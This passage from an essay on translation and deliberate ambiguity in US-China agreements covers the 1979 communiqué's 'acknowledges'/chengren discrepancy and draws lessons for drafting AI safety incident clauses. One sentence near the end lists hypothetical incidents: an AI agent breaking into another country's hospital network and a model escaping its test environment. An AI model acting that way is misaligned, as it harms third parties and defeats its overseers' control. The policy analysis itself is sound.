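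Suppose the incident agreement is a treaty with authentic texts in English and Chinese. Lawyers would presume that "security incident" and anquan shijian mean the same thing, then look at the surrounding clauses and the negotiating record. If the meanings still differed and the treaty's purpose was to prevent crises caused by misunderstanding, the wider Chinese meaning would probably prevail, since an unexplained malfunction can start a crisis as easily as an attack.

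This would be little help to an official who has to decide in the middle of the night whether to call Beijing. It might not help the lawyers much either, because neither country accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so each could insist on its own reading. Article 33 also applies only to treaties, and most of what governments have agreed on AI safety so far is in statements and declarations.

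### "Acknowledges" and chengren

The best-known difference between the English and Chinese versions of an agreed text is in the communiqué of 15 December 1978, in which the United States and China announced that they would establish diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. The English version uses one verb for the American view of Beijing's government and another for the American view of Taiwan, while the Chinese version uses the same verb for both.

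| Subject | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1972: there is one China, and Taiwan is part of it | "acknowledges" | renshi dao (认识到, "to be aware that") |
| 1979: Beijing's government is the sole legal government of China | "recognizes" | chengren (承认, "to admit" or "to recognise") |
| 1979: there is one China, and Taiwan is part of it | "acknowledges" | chengren |

A reader of the Chinese text alone could conclude that the United States accepted China's claim to Taiwan, while a reader of the English alone would conclude that the United States only noted the claim.

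Michel Oksenberg, a China specialist on the White House's National Security Council staff, explained the problem two days after relations began, in a memo published as *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979). He wrote that the White House had worked entirely from the English and "never saw the Chinese translation" during the final negotiations. Leonard Woodcock, who led the American mission in Beijing, had assured Washington that the translation was fine.

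According to notes by State Department historians, Stapleton Roy, a diplomat at the mission, noticed the change late on 15 December, when he read the Chinese text. The mission didn't warn Washington because the Chinese had said that the wording made no difference of substance, several dictionaries supported this, the announcement was imminent, and the talks were secret.

The Chinese side chose chengren deliberately. Shi Yanhua, a Chinese Foreign Ministry translator, later recalled that Zhang Wenjin, then a vice-minister, had settled on it himself because it suited China's position better. The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *The One-China Policy* says that Chinese negotiators "insisted" on the word, but this fits poorly with the memo, since nobody at the White House had seen the Chinese text and could have disputed it.

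The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Beijing's "One China Principle" and the U.S. "One China Policy"* (2026) calls the change from "acknowledge" to *chengren* a "deliberate mistranslation". CCP Watch (2017) found the same change in China's communiqués with three of the five countries it compared. The commission cites an article by Jessica Drun from the same week as the CCP Watch piece, and the two are evidently the same article, so these aren't independent judgments.

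The choice of chengren was deliberate, but calling it a mistranslation is only partly right. The word can mean "acknowledge", and Oksenberg pointed out that Britain had already accepted that translation. The stronger objection is that the Chinese text uses one word for two ideas that the English text separates. Chinese officials can keep the two ideas apart when they write in English, as in an account on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which says that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan and "recognizes" the government in Beijing.

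Washington has answered that the English text counts. Oksenberg suggested saying that both sides had worked from the English and that "we have signed no documents". Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Senate that "we regard the English text as being the binding text", according to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. "One China" Policy, and Why Does it Matter?*. A Stimson Center commentary also rejects the idea that the United States accepted in Chinese what it had refused in English. Beijing says the Chinese text also binds the United States.

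The communiqué has no clause on which language prevails. If a court treated it as a treaty and applied Article 33, it would probably adopt the American reading. Chengren can, at a stretch, mean "acknowledge", but "acknowledge" can hardly mean "recognise" in a text that uses "recognizes" a few lines earlier. No court is likely to hear the case, though, and a ruling wouldn't change what either government wants for Taiwan. Two resolutions before Congress would still reaffirm that the United States only "acknowledges" China's claim, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) reports.

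### When vagueness helps and when it doesn't

Despite this disagreement in the text, the two governments agreed to exchange ambassadors on 1 March 1979. If they had insisted on the same meaning in both languages, they might have had no agreement, which is the best argument for deliberate ambiguity. Each government can describe the deal to its own public in words it can defend, and officials can move on to other issues.

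The Taiwan sentence can stay ambiguous because it doesn't require anybody to do anything. By contrast, UN Security Council Resolution 242, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, calls on Israel to withdraw its forces. The English text reads "from territories occupied" in that year's war, while the French reads *des territoires occupés*, which can mean "from the occupied territories", that is, all of them. Governments have argued ever since about how much land the resolution covers.

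An agreement that inspectors have to check needs much more exact wording. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted each deployed heavy bomber as one nuclear warhead. A bomber can carry many more, but inspectors could apply the rule and get the same answer in English and Russian.

AI agreements need both general and specific language. The two governments can call their talks an AI dialogue and an SI dialogue without much harm, and a preamble can promise "human control" in general terms. The clause on incidents needs a list of specific events, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's hospital network or a model escaping from its test environment. The list could avoid the words "safety" and "security", so negotiators wouldn't have to agree on what anquan means, though they would still have to decide in the meeting whether malfunctions count.

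Precise wording can prevent an agreement. A government may refuse to sign a list that would oblige it to admit embarrassing failures, whereas a vaguer text might at least have kept the two sides talking and led to something better. I think this is a fair argument for vague wording in a first statement, but a poor one for an emergency channel, where the disagreement hidden by the wording would come out during the emergency.

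AI changes so quickly that any list in an AI agreement will soon be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. Its members can change the annex of dangerous chemicals without amending the whole treaty, as they did in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents. The convention has six authentic texts, including Chinese and English, but the annex identifies many chemicals by a registry number that is the same in all six. An AI agreement could similarly specify a named version of a test and a pass mark. A phrase like "without human approval" would still need translating, and the negotiators would have to decide what counts as approval in each language.
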